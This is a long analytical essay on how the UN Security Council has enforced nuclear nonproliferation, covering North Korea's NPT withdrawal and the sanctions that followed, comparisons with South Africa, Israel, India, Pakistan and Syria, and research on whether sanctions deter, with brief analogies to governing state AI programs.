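North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, according to its state news agency, KCNA. The treaty gives new parties 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but North Korea took about six years. It blamed the delay on American nuclear weapons in South Korea and military exercises there. Mutalov recounts that when North Korea declared its nuclear material in 1992, inspectors found that it had left out some plutonium and a plant it was building to extract more. The IAEA asked for a special inspection, which would have given it access to undeclared sites, and North Korea refused.

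In February 1993 the IAEA Board gave North Korea a last chance to comply, in a resolution that deliberately avoided the word "non-compliance". But on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. According to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), it cited an American and South Korean military exercise and a lack of objectivity among IAEA inspectors. In April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council.

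This was close to an ideal case for enforcing the treaty. North Korea was still a party, inspectors had caught it hiding material, and the notice period gave the Council until June to act. Yet in resolution 825 of 11 May the Council only "called upon" North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honor its safeguards agreement. This wording created no legal obligation. Bunn and Rhinelander report in *NPT Withdrawal* that the four permanent members other than China, and most of the elected ones, seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and not make nuclear weapons. China's opposition reduced the demand to a request. China still abstained on the weaker text, as did Pakistan, and the other 13 members voted in favor (UN Security Council, 1993).

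North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. The next year, former US president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, and the United States and North Korea negotiated the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring, and the United States promised reactors that are harder to use for weapons. The freeze lasted until the deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

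### Leaving with one day's notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. Article X requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already given all but one day of that notice in 1993. It also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" (PBS, 2003).

Hardly anyone accepted North Korea's claim that one day's notice was enough. ElBaradei noted that withdrawal takes effect only after three months, according to documents collected by the Acronym Institute. But rejecting the one-day notice may only move North Korea's departure to April 2003. North Korea never left only if a faulty notice cancels the withdrawal altogether. Japan took roughly this position in April, when it said that North Korea was still bound because it had not followed the proper procedure (reported by VOA). Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal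 from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, doubts that this follows. Article X words the notice as a promise, not a condition of leaving, so a state might leave at once and owe compensation to anyone harmed by the short notice.

Lawyers also disagree about whether North Korea's reasons for leaving met the treaty's requirements. A party may withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its supreme interests. Kirgis reads this as leaving the judgment to the party, perhaps subject to a duty of good faith that the treaty assigns nobody to check. Mutalov replies that the events must still concern nuclear weapons, and that the military exercises North Korea cited in 1993 did not, since the United States had removed its tactical nuclear weapons from the peninsula. That objection works less well for 2003, because North Korea then said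 the United States had singled it out for a pre-emptive nuclear attack, a claim that concerned nuclear weapons even if it was false or insincere.

Bunn and Rhinelander think the Security Council could have stopped the withdrawal whatever its merits. They base this on the exit clause's drafting history. In 1967 the American and Soviet negotiators copied much of the clause from the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, then added a requirement to notify the Council and give reasons. When Brazil complained that this narrowed the right to leave, the Soviet delegate agreed but defended the change by citing the Council's responsibility for peace. This is good evidence that the drafters wanted the Council to have a chance to intervene, but it doesn't settle North Korea's status because the Council never used that chance.

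In February 2003 the IAEA Board referred North Korea to the Council a second time, and the Council's members expressed concern and said they would follow developments. China again opposed anything stronger and insisted on negotiations, and from August it hosted talks with the United States, Russia, Japan and both Koreas. In September 2005 North Korea promised in those talks to abandon its nuclear programs and return to the NPT in exchange for energy aid and security assurances, but it did neither.

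In ten years, the Council had received two referrals over North Korea's breaches of an agreement that plainly bound the country at the time, but had not issued it a single binding order. If treaty breaches were what led the Council to act, it should have imposed sanctions in 1993.

### The missiles and the test

In July 2006 North Korea launched several ballistic missiles. No treaty forbade this, but Japan, then an elected member of the Council, raised the matter there. The Council unanimously demanded in resolution 1695 that North Korea suspend its missile program. Russia and China insisted that the resolution leave out any reference to Chapter VII because, according to Mutalov, they feared the United States would use such a reference to justify economic or military action of its own.

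North Korea then said it would test a nuclear device. On 6 October the Council warned it not to, but North Korea carried out the test on 9 October. On 14 October the Council adopted resolution 1718 by 15 votes to none, this time acting under Chapter VII (UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 1718 (2006)*, 2006). China, which had prevented a binding order in 1993 and 2003, voted for the sanctions.

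The test was the new fact. North Korea's relationship to the treaty had not changed since 2003, and inspectors had found nothing new because North Korea had expelled them. The test ended the argument about what the plutonium was for, and North Korea carried it out three days after the whole Council, including China, told it not to. In its statement on the vote, the United States emphasized this defiance. It recalled the demands the Council had made three months earlier and complained that North Korea had chosen "a disturbingly different path" (US State Department, 2006).

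### What the Council thought it was enforcing

In resolution 1718, the Council demanded that North Korea "not conduct any further nuclear test or launch of a ballistic missile". It also demanded that North Korea retract its announced withdrawal from the NPT, return to the treaty and accept safeguards, according to UN News' *Security Council imposes sanctions on DPR Korea after its claimed nuclear test*. The Council avoided deciding whether North Korea had left the treaty by demanding both a retraction, which is possible only if it had not left, and a return, which is possible only if it had.

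Parts of the resolution support the view that the Council was still relying on the treaty. The Council decided that North Korea must act in accordance with the "obligations applicable to parties" to the NPT and with the terms of its old safeguards agreement. Under its Article 26, that agreement lasted only as long as North Korea belonged to the treaty, so if North Korea had left, the Council was reimposing terms that had expired. On this view, governments were still punishing North Korea for breaking its treaty commitments, and a state cannot escape the consequences of a violation by withdrawing afterwards. France had made a similar argument in 2004, when it proposed that a state leaving the NPT should remain responsible for violations it had committed as a member.

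The other view is that the Council needed only a threat to the peace. The Council determined in the resolution's preamble that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security", and linked this to the tension the test had caused. Kirgis had predicted this route three years earlier. He wrote that even if the withdrawal was valid and immediate, the Council could treat it, combined with missile tests, restarted reactors and expelled inspectors, as a threat to the peace and impose sanctions on its own initiative. The Council also ordered North Korea to stop launching ballistic missiles, an obligation the NPT does not contain.

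The second view is clearly the better account of the Council's legal power. Council members did not have to decide whether North Korea was still a party to the treaty before voting, and the sanctions would have the same force either way. Later practice also supports this view. In 2026 the IAEA described North Korea's enrichment work as a violation of Security Council resolutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. The agency could make that finding without taking a position on the 2003 withdrawal.

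The Council could still impose an elaborate set of rules in a few lines by referring to the duties of NPT parties. It would soon do the same with Iran.

The case shows that a baseline need not still bind the target, but it doesn't settle whether the target must once have accepted it. North Korea had joined the NPT, broken its safeguards agreement and left before testing a nuclear weapon. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that it had benefited from technology and information that other countries may have shared because they trusted its promises. Governments may well resent a test by such a state more than the same test by a state that had promised nothing.

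### Why China and Russia voted yes until 2017

North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, and the Council adopted a series of increasingly severe sanctions resolutions over the same period. All fifteen members voted for each one.

The first measures targeted weapons and the people who build them. In 2006 the Council banned trade with North Korea in major arms and in goods for its nuclear and missile programs, banned the export of luxury goods to the country, and set up a committee to supervise the sanctions. Resolution 1874 of 2009 added cargo inspections and financial restrictions. In 2016 and 2017 the Council extended the sanctions to the wider economy. It banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron and several other metals, limited its supply of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year, and ordered every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

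China's votes for sanctions on North Korea count against the claim that the Council sanctions only states without a protector. China has had a defense treaty with North Korea since 1961, and by early 2006 it had twice shielded North Korea from binding action. Anyone judging from that record would have considered North Korea protected and wrongly predicted that the Council would not sanction it.

China and Russia probably came to support the sanctions for several reasons. As nuclear-weapon states, both gain from keeping the number of such states small. A North Korean arsenal could also lead others in the region to build their own, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* warned in 2003. Mutalov attributes the consensus of 2016 and 2017 to North Korea's increasingly powerful tests and frequent missile launches, and to pressure from the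 first Trump administration, which wanted sanctions it could later trade away in negotiations.

Voting yes also gave Russia and China influence over what the sanctions contained. In resolution 1718 the Council limited itself to measures under Article 41, which excludes military force. This addressed the worry that had led the two governments to resist Chapter VII in July. The Council never cut off North Korea's crude oil, most of which comes from China. Because China was by far North Korea's largest trading partner, Chinese customs officers would largely determine how much the sanctions hurt. A government with that much control over enforcement can accept strict wording more easily than one that depends on others to enforce it.

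### The promise of more sanctions, and the veto

Enforcement of the sanctions weakened before support for them in Security Council votes did. According to Mutalov, neither China nor Russia seriously tried to send all North Korean workers home, and a 2019 report put North Korea's oil imports at seven times the limit, with those two countries as the main suppliers. Still, he thinks that up to 2021 they wanted only to loosen the sanctions. They proposed lifting the bans on exports such as seafood and statues, but not the other sanctions.

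In 2022 North Korea launched about 90 missiles, more than in any previous year. The Security Council had already said in resolution 2397 of December 2017 that it "will take action to restrict further" North Korea's oil supply if North Korea tested another nuclear device or launched a missile of intercontinental range. The United States therefore proposed a lower oil limit. On 26 May 2022 thirteen members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it, the first time either had vetoed a resolution on North Korea.

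All five permanent members had voted for the promise in 2017. Its wording made the penalty look automatic, but imposing it required another resolution, which any of them could veto. The snapback mechanism in the Iran deal avoided this problem.

By then they had less reason to agree. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia came to rely on North Korea for military supplies, which it could not buy without violating the arms embargo it had voted for. A panel of experts attached to the sanctions committee investigated such violations and documented the growing military and economic links between the two countries. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained. In June Russia and North Korea signed a treaty promising each other military assistance if attacked, and later that year North Korea sent about 11,000 or 12,000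 troops to help Russia fight.

Russia could end the panel alone because the panel needed a new mandate every year. The sanctions have no expiry date, so Russia cannot end them without the consent of the United States, Britain and France. For this reason, Russia and China have asked for time limits on all the North Korea sanctions. Vedomosti's *МИД РФ* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Andrei Rudenko, was still calling in September 2026 for a review of the sanctions system, which he described as open-ended and inhumane. Unlike with Iran, Russia does not claim that the sanctions have ceased to exist.

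The committee itself still does some work. It amended an entry on its sanctions list on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). But according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), it had no chair in August because Council members were still arguing over the year's committee posts, in part because of the Iran committee.

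### Monitors without a UN mandate

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to replace the panel. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Russia cannot veto the team's work because the Security Council has no part in it.

MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) shows roughly what such a body can do. It names at least 17 countries where North Koreans were working despite the 2019 deadline. China had an estimated 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia 15,000 to 30,000, including some who build military drones in Tatarstan. The team found that Russia disguises workers as students by giving them student visas. It contacted 35 governments before publication so that they could respond or take action.

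These findings come from the members' own intelligence and from public sources, and all eleven members are Western states or American allies. The old panel included experts from China and Russia, which made it harder to dismiss. North Korea called the new team a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*), as the target of an investigation might be expected to do. Mutalov raises the more serious problem that governments with no say in creating the team may not cooperate with it or act on its recommendations.

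The team's members can at least act on its findings themselves. In October 2026 they and the European Union called for continued enforcement of the UN sanctions and welcomed new American, Australian and EU measures against North Korea's cyber activities and its use of overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Those measures affect banks and companies that do business with the West, but have much less effect on a Russian drone factory.

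### Less money, more warheads

For a time, the later sanctions took away much of North Korea's export income. Coal alone brought in $1.2 billion in 2016, about 40 percent of export revenue, before the Council banned the trade. South Korea's trade promotion agency, KOTRA, estimated that recorded exports fell by 86 percent in 2018, to roughly $240 million. A fall that large, straight after the bans, is hard to explain any other way, though the figures leave out smuggling. From 2020, the effect of sanctions is hard to isolate because North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic.

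Much of the money seems to be coming back. In June 2026 a Seoul human rights group and the British research group Data Desk reported that coal and mineral exports had rebounded without UN oversight, through shipping networks in China and Russia (AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026)). The ban on overseas workers may never have achieved much. Mutalov cites 2017 figures of nearly 50,000 workers in China and about 30,000 in Russia, with income of around $500 million. The monitoring team estimates 35,600 to 101,280 workers worldwide in recent years, and income of $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The ranges are too wide to show whether the numbers rose or fell, but there is no sign in them of the near-total end that the Council ordered.

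The nuclear program kept growing both when income collapsed and when it recovered. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that North Korea had 60 assembled warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, and enough material for as many as 90, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. These are outsiders' estimates because the IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, though the agency can still detect a good deal from a distance. Egypt Independent reported that in September 2026 the agency described a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). The agency based that figure partly on photographs of a visit. It also saw signs that an annex at a second site, Kangson, had started enriching uranium in January. By November, the older plant at Yongbyon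 was expanding as well, according to Euronews' *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

Sanctions may still have made the program slower or more expensive. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, but some of the lost coal money would presumably have gone into weapons. The program was also unusually hard to impede by cutting off imports. Bunn and Rhinelander note that North Korea copied its plutonium reactor from a British one whose design was public and probably fueled it largely with uranium from its own mines. An embargo can do more against a program that depends on foreign suppliers.

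The clearest interruption to North Korea's nuclear program came before any of these sanctions, when the Agreed Framework froze plutonium production for about eight years. The deal had a serious gap, because North Korea secretly began enriching uranium while it was in force. But it blocked one route to the bomb during that time, which the Council's sanctions have not done since 2006.

A new bargain with North Korea looks unlikely. Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026, and on 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents discussed the Korean Peninsula at their first three-way summit and pledged to cooperate more on nuclear nonproliferation (Reddy, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin discuss North Korea, nuclear risks at first trilateral*). But within days, Euronews' *North Korea leader highlights security after Trump talks no-show* (2026) reported that Kim Jong Un had rebuffed Donald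 Trump's offer of talks.

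## South Africa, Israel, India, Pakistan and Syria: how other nuclear programs were treated

Iran and North Korea had joined the NPT, so their cases don't show how the Security Council treats a nuclear program in a country that has not joined. South Africa in 1977, Israel in 1981, and India and Pakistan in 1998 were outside the treaty. Syria is a useful comparison because it belonged to the treaty and broke its safeguards agreement, but had allies among the Council's permanent members.

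| Country and year | In the NPT? | Signs of a protector before the vote | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1977 | no | Western vetoes on its behalf | binding arms embargo with a nuclear clause |
| Israel, 1981 | no | American vetoes on its behalf | asked it to accept safeguards |
| India and Pakistan, 1998 | no | India close to Russia, Pakistan to China | condemned the tests, imposed no sanctions |
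| Syria, 2011 | yes | Russian and Chinese veto threats | held a briefing |

### South Africa: a nuclear clause in an embargo about apartheid

On 4 November 1977 the Security Council voted unanimously to order every state to stop supplying South Africa with arms. These were the first binding sanctions it had imposed on a UN member.

The Council's main grounds in *Security Council resolution 418 (1977)* were the killing of black South Africans, including schoolchildren, and the government's attacks on neighboring countries, which the preamble condemns. Only one line of the preamble expresses grave concern that South Africa was about to produce nuclear weapons. In August 1977, the Soviet Union had told the United States about what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Council determined that South Africa's acquisition of arms, given the government's "policies and acts",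 was a threat to peace.

In paragraph 4, the nuclear clause, the Council "further decides" that all states must refrain from cooperating with South Africa "in the manufacture and development of nuclear weapons". The obligation falls on suppliers. The Council did not order South Africa to stop its program or admit inspectors, and it did not restrict civilian nuclear trade, so a French consortium could continue building a power station near Cape Town. But the clause did bind governments that had made no such promise under the NPT, including France and China, which did not join the treaty until 1992, and India and Pakistan, which have never joined. India and Pakistan both held Council seats at the time and voted yes, as the UN Security Council's voting record shows.

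South Africa's case shows that the Council can impose binding measures on a weapons program without a treaty baseline. It is still a weak precedent for sanctions on a program alone, because the nuclear clause depended on an embargo that members wanted for other reasons. For AI, the case suggests that the Council could include a ban on supplying chips or computing power in sanctions on a government that is already widely condemned, without first agreeing on what makes an AI program illegal.

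South Africa also had protectors in the United States, Britain and France, which vetoed drafts containing a mandatory arms embargo in 1975 and 1976, and wider measures on 31 October 1977. Four days later they voted for resolution 418, which imposed an arms embargo. Since the first veto, in June 1975, the police had killed hundreds of people in the Soweto uprising, and the activist Steve Biko had died in custody. Shielding South Africa completely had become embarrassing, and an arms embargo harmed the three governments' interests less than the economic sanctions they had just blocked. A state's protectors may accept the measures they mind least, as China later did when it agreed to sanctions on North Korea but kept crude oil out of them.

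The embargo did not stop South Africa from building six nuclear devices. Its immediate effect was limited because the country already made most of its own weapons, according to EBSCO's *United Nations Imposes an Arms Embargo on South Africa*. President F. W. de Klerk's government had dismantled the devices by 1991, three years before the first election open to all South Africans, although Mutalov places the disarmament after the transition to majority rule. By that year the war in neighboring Angola had wound down, the Cold War was ending and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. The arms embargo was part of that isolation, but it is hard to attribute much of the disarmament to it.

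### Israel: a request that nobody enforced

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had placed the reactor under safeguards. Israel had not joined the treaty and did not allow IAEA inspections of its reactor at Dimona.

On 19 June the Council unanimously adopted resolution 487, in which it strongly condemned the attack and called upon Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities" under IAEA safeguards. The request was not binding and had no deadline or penalty. The United States voted for the text after making sure it contained no sanctions. Israel did not comply, and the Council did not follow up.

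Besides using its veto, the United States made deals to keep the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals "opaque", which Bell (2023) lists among its methods of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. A state that neither tests nor announces a bomb gives its neighbors less reason to build one, and it gives the Council no event to react to. Israel has never openly carried out a test like the one that led to sanctions on North Korea.

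Israel resembled South Africa in most of the ways relevant to the argument about treaties. Both were outside the NPT, were suspected of building nuclear weapons, and had attacked other states. They differed in how far their Western protectors would go to shield them, which has nothing to do with treaty law.

### India and Pakistan: condemned but not sanctioned

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. The tests broke no treaty, because neither country had joined the NPT or signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which had not entered into force.

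The Council nevertheless condemned the tests unanimously on 6 June in resolution 1172, printed in the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998). It demanded that the two countries stop testing and called upon them to end their nuclear weapons programs. It also urged them to join both treaties and encouraged other states to prevent exports that could help the programs. The Council used the word "decides" only to keep the matter on its agenda. Governments that treat "demands" as binding can argue that India and Pakistan are obliged not to test, but under the stricter American reading the resolution creates no obligations.

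The Council could have gone further. In the preamble, it repeated its president's January 1992 statement that the spread of weapons of mass destruction is a threat to international peace and security, which is the finding Article 39 of the Charter requires before sanctions. But it described the tests themselves only as a serious threat to "global efforts towards nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament".

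The Council applied the NPT's categories to India and Pakistan in the resolution, although neither country was bound by the treaty and both had rejected those categories. Members recalled that under the treaty neither can have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan's representative, Ahmad Kamal, objected that the Council was dealing with non-proliferation, which was "strictly not within its competence". He called the resolution an attempt by the five official nuclear powers to make their own arsenals look legitimate. He also said, wrongly, that the Council was enforcing non-proliferation for the first time. It had ordered Iraq to dismantle its weapons programs in 1991, after the invasion of Kuwait.

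Other delegations were also uneasy about consistency. Costa Rica, a sponsor of the resolution, admitted that the Council had never protested earlier nuclear tests, "for reasons of global balance". Egypt and Iran complained that Israel was still outside the treaty and its safeguards, seventeen years after resolution 487, and the United Arab Emirates accused the Council of a double standard.

India and Pakistan had broken no promise, and Russia, a longstanding supplier of arms to India, opposed sanctions on them. Either fact could explain why they escaped sanctions, and it isn't possible to tell from this case which one did. Russia's representative, Sergey Lavrov, called the economic penalties that some governments had already imposed unjustified "on humanitarian and other grounds", and pointed out that the resolution contained none. He didn't argue that India was free to test because it had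 signed nothing.

A government's treaty record might also matter as evidence of its intentions, apart from any legal obligation. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments deciding whether to punish a violator look at which nonproliferation agreements it has joined, because the pattern reveals what it wants and how likely punishment is to succeed. On this view, a government that has refused every agreement may look too determined for sanctions to be worthwhile. A voluntary AI agreement might provide the same kind of evidence without defining any offense.

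### The American sanctions and how quickly they ended

National governments imposed their own penalties. Australia suspended non-humanitarian aid. The White House announced sanctions on India on 13 May, the day of the second round of tests, and Japan announced measures of its own that day, according to a document collection from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA). The president had little choice under the Glenn Amendment, passed in 1994. Any country outside the five official nuclear powers that tested a nuclear device would lose American aid, arms sales and government credit, as well as American support for its World Bank loans.

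Congress began to loosen these sanctions within about two months by exempting credit for food exports, so that American farmers could keep selling wheat to Pakistan. In October 1998 it let the president waive most of the rest for a year, and President Clinton began to do so that year. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions on both countries on 22 September 2001. The United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September, and it had already been seeking closer ties with India.

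India later gained access to nuclear trade that the NPT was supposed to reserve for its members. Exporting countries had founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules for nuclear trade, in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group requires countries outside the five official nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities before they can buy reactors or fuel. In September 2008 it exempted India, which had agreed to put only its civilian facilities under safeguards. The group works by consensus, so all five permanent members of the Security Council, as members of the group, had to let the exemption pass. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it.

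India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, but the resolution probably had little to do with that, because India had announced a moratorium before the Council voted. Both continued to build warheads, and each now has well over a hundred.

### Syria: a breach that went unpunished

Syria had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the east of the country. The following April the United States told the IAEA that the building had been an unfinished reactor, and American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had helped build it. Inspectors visited the site in June 2008, but Syria refused to let them return for years.

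After three years of studying satellite images, intelligence and public sources, the agency reported in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that the agency's safeguards experts were virtually certain and that its lawyers had added "very likely" out of caution. Several governments then cited that wording as a reason not to vote for a referral.

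On 9 June the IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Council by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* lists the opponents as Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela. Brazil, India and South Africa, which all held Council seats that year, abstained.

The Secretary-General forwarded the IAEA Board's finding on Syria to the Security Council on 16 June 2011 (United Nations, *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General*, 2011). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that an IAEA official briefed the members behind closed doors on 14 July and that they took no action. Russia argued that the Syrian site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat to international peace and security". *After UN's Nuclear Meeting on Syria, Russia Calls It History* (Lee, 2011) quotes a Russian diplomat who said the Council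 existed for threats to peace, "not for history". China's deputy representative told reporters before the meeting that the issue did not belong in the Council.

This was a respectable legal argument, since a safeguards breach is not automatically a threat to the peace. Hibbs notes that even some governments that supported the referral had trouble accepting the American claim that a destroyed reactor threatened world peace. But Russia and China assumed that Israel had destroyed everything that mattered. In 2026 the IAEA reported that Syria had also failed to declare a plant for making reactor fuel and a site for storing it, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Inspectors found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, most of it already made into fuel. Without a reactor, that uranium was far from usable in a weapon, but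 it was undeclared nuclear material in a country that kept inspectors out, and the Council had the authority to demand access.

Russia had other reasons to vote no. Hibbs points to its comfortable relationship with President Bashar al-Assad and its anger at NATO, which was then helping rebels in Libya overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Before the Board voted, there were also signs that Russia and China would protect Assad in the Security Council. On 8 June European governments circulated a draft Council resolution condemning his crackdown on protesters, but they later withdrew it because Russia and China threatened to veto it. The day before the Council's July meeting, Security Council Report's *Briefing by the IAEA* (2011) predicted that Russia and China were unlikely to want action. Whether Syria had broken a treaty was, on its own, a poor basis for predicting whether the Council would impose sanctions.

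The Syrian case ended without UN sanctions. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government gave inspectors access, and in July 2026 it reported finding a store of nuclear material. The material will stay in Syria under IAEA supervision (Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said the reactor had been "almost completed" and was of a type well suited to making weapons material, but added that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

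On 9 September 2026, the day it referred Iran to the Council for the second time, the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. An Israeli air raid had stopped Syria's program, and a change of government let inspectors find out what it had been. Britain's representative still wanted to know where the uranium had come from and encouraged Syria to accept wider inspections (Farrey (2026), in *Syria*).

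### The sanctions that nobody had to impose

In all these cases, the government went ahead with a program. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that looking only at such governments makes sanctions seem much weaker than they are.

Miller, a political scientist, studies American rather than UN sanctions. He argues that leaders consider the likely penalties before they begin a nuclear weapons program. Leaders whose countries depend on American trade and military protection have a lot to lose, so a believable threat will stop many of them from starting. Those who start anyway tend to run isolated countries that sanctions can't hurt very much, so they carry on after the United States sanctions them.

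Suppose ten governments are thinking about building a nuclear bomb, and seven of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions stops those seven. The other three go ahead, and the sanctions then imposed on them don't change their minds. Someone who counts only imposed sanctions will find three failures and no successes, even though the policy prevented seven programs. Social scientists call this a *selection effect*, because the cases that are easy to observe are not a representative sample.

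To test the argument, Miller examined whether countries around the world that depended more on the United States showed more nuclear restraint between 1950 and 2000. He also collected a new set of cases of American nonproliferation sanctions and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He argues that laws Congress passed in the late 1970s made American threats credible. After that, he finds, sanctions deterred countries from starting nuclear programs but did not halt those already under way. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from about the time the study appeared, nearly a dozen countries began programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since.

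The United States pressured both Taiwan and South Korea over their nuclear programs, and the Security Council played no part in either case. Taiwan began working toward a bomb after China's first test in 1964, and by the mid-1970s American officials suspected it of preparing to extract plutonium. It was vulnerable to pressure because it relied on the United States for its defense and for the fuel in its nuclear power stations. When the United States threatened in 1976 and 1977 to end nuclear cooperation, Taiwan promised to give up the work and let American experts check. It secretly resumed some of the work in the 1980s. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with the evidence, the United States made Taiwan shut down the research reactor involved. South Korea gave in to similar pressure in January 1976 and canceled the purchase of a French plutonium plant.

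Both countries had already started their programs, so they are better examples of threats stopping a program than of threats deterring one. Miller explains in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a threat can stop an existing program if the country depends on the United States and underestimated the chance of sanctions when it began. Such mistakes should become rarer once everyone knows that the threat is real.

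Reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject mostly found his case convincing, but they doubted that American threats fully explained the results. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports in the same years, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. In Coe's view, each superpower held back its own allies because it expected the other to do the same, and neither could have stopped the spread of nuclear weapons alone. If Coe is right, American threats worked partly because the United States' main rival cooperated. Restraining AI programs by similar means might then depend on cooperation between the United States and China, even if neither brought the matter to the Council.

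In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Miller argues that a government will give in to threats only if it expects to escape punishment by doing so. He thinks the United States has badly damaged that expectation. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under crippling sanctions. Gaddafi gave up Libya's program in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow him. In 2018 the United States restored sanctions on Iran even though Iran was complying with the nuclear deal.

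### How often UN sanctions succeed

Success rates for UN sanctions usually come from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international research network led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert. Its researchers divided the Council's targeted sanctions from 1991 to 2013 into about sixty episodes. They judged each episode against three possible aims: changing the target's behavior, limiting what it could do, and signaling that it had broken a norm. An episode counted as effective only if the aim was largely met and the UN measures had contributed.

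By that standard, sanctions changed the target's behavior in about 10 percent of episodes. They succeeded in constraining the target, or in sending a signal, in a little over a quarter. Iran and North Korea roughly fit this pattern.

The consortium's figures don't contradict Miller's. The consortium's data leave out governments that gave up their plans for fear of sanctions, so the 10 percent rate doesn't measure deterrence. Most of the episodes also concern armed conflicts, mainly civil wars and rebel groups, and only a few involve nuclear programs. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a government will do about a laboratory it considers vital. Nearly all the episodes also involved negotiations, so the researchers had to judge how much of the outcome was due to the sanctions.

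Miller's data can show that dependent countries started fewer programs, but nobody can observe the programs that leaders decided against or be sure why they did so. The data also concern threats by one powerful country whose laws required it to act. The Council can rarely make such a threat, because a leader considering a forbidden program can hope for a veto. The data also don't cover the main UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea, which began in 2006, six years after Miller's statistical sample ends.

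## Missiles and non-state actors: Council measures without a treaty

All the countries discussed so far were working on a technology that the NPT regulates, though some had never joined the treaty. No comparable treaty covers ballistic missiles, and Mutalov finds no rule of customary law against testing or spreading them. The closest equivalent is the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a voluntary agreement whose members promise to show "maximum restraint" in developing missiles and to give advance notice of launches. North Korea and Iran have not joined it and are the two states that vote against the General Assembly's regular resolutions supporting it.

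In December 2002, Spanish and American forces stopped a North Korean ship, the So San, that was carrying 15 Scud missiles to Yemen. They let it go because maritime law gave them no grounds to seize the cargo. Less than four years later, the Security Council ordered every state to stop buying missiles from North Korea.

### Missiles as carriers of nuclear weapons

In resolution 1695, the Council demanded that North Korea suspend its missile program. In resolution 1718, it made that demand binding and also ordered North Korea to abandon the program altogether. The Council moved more slowly on Iran. Resolution 1737 restricted supplies for Iran's missile work but did not forbid Iran's own launches. The Council added that ban in 2010 with resolution 1929, which covers all activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons".

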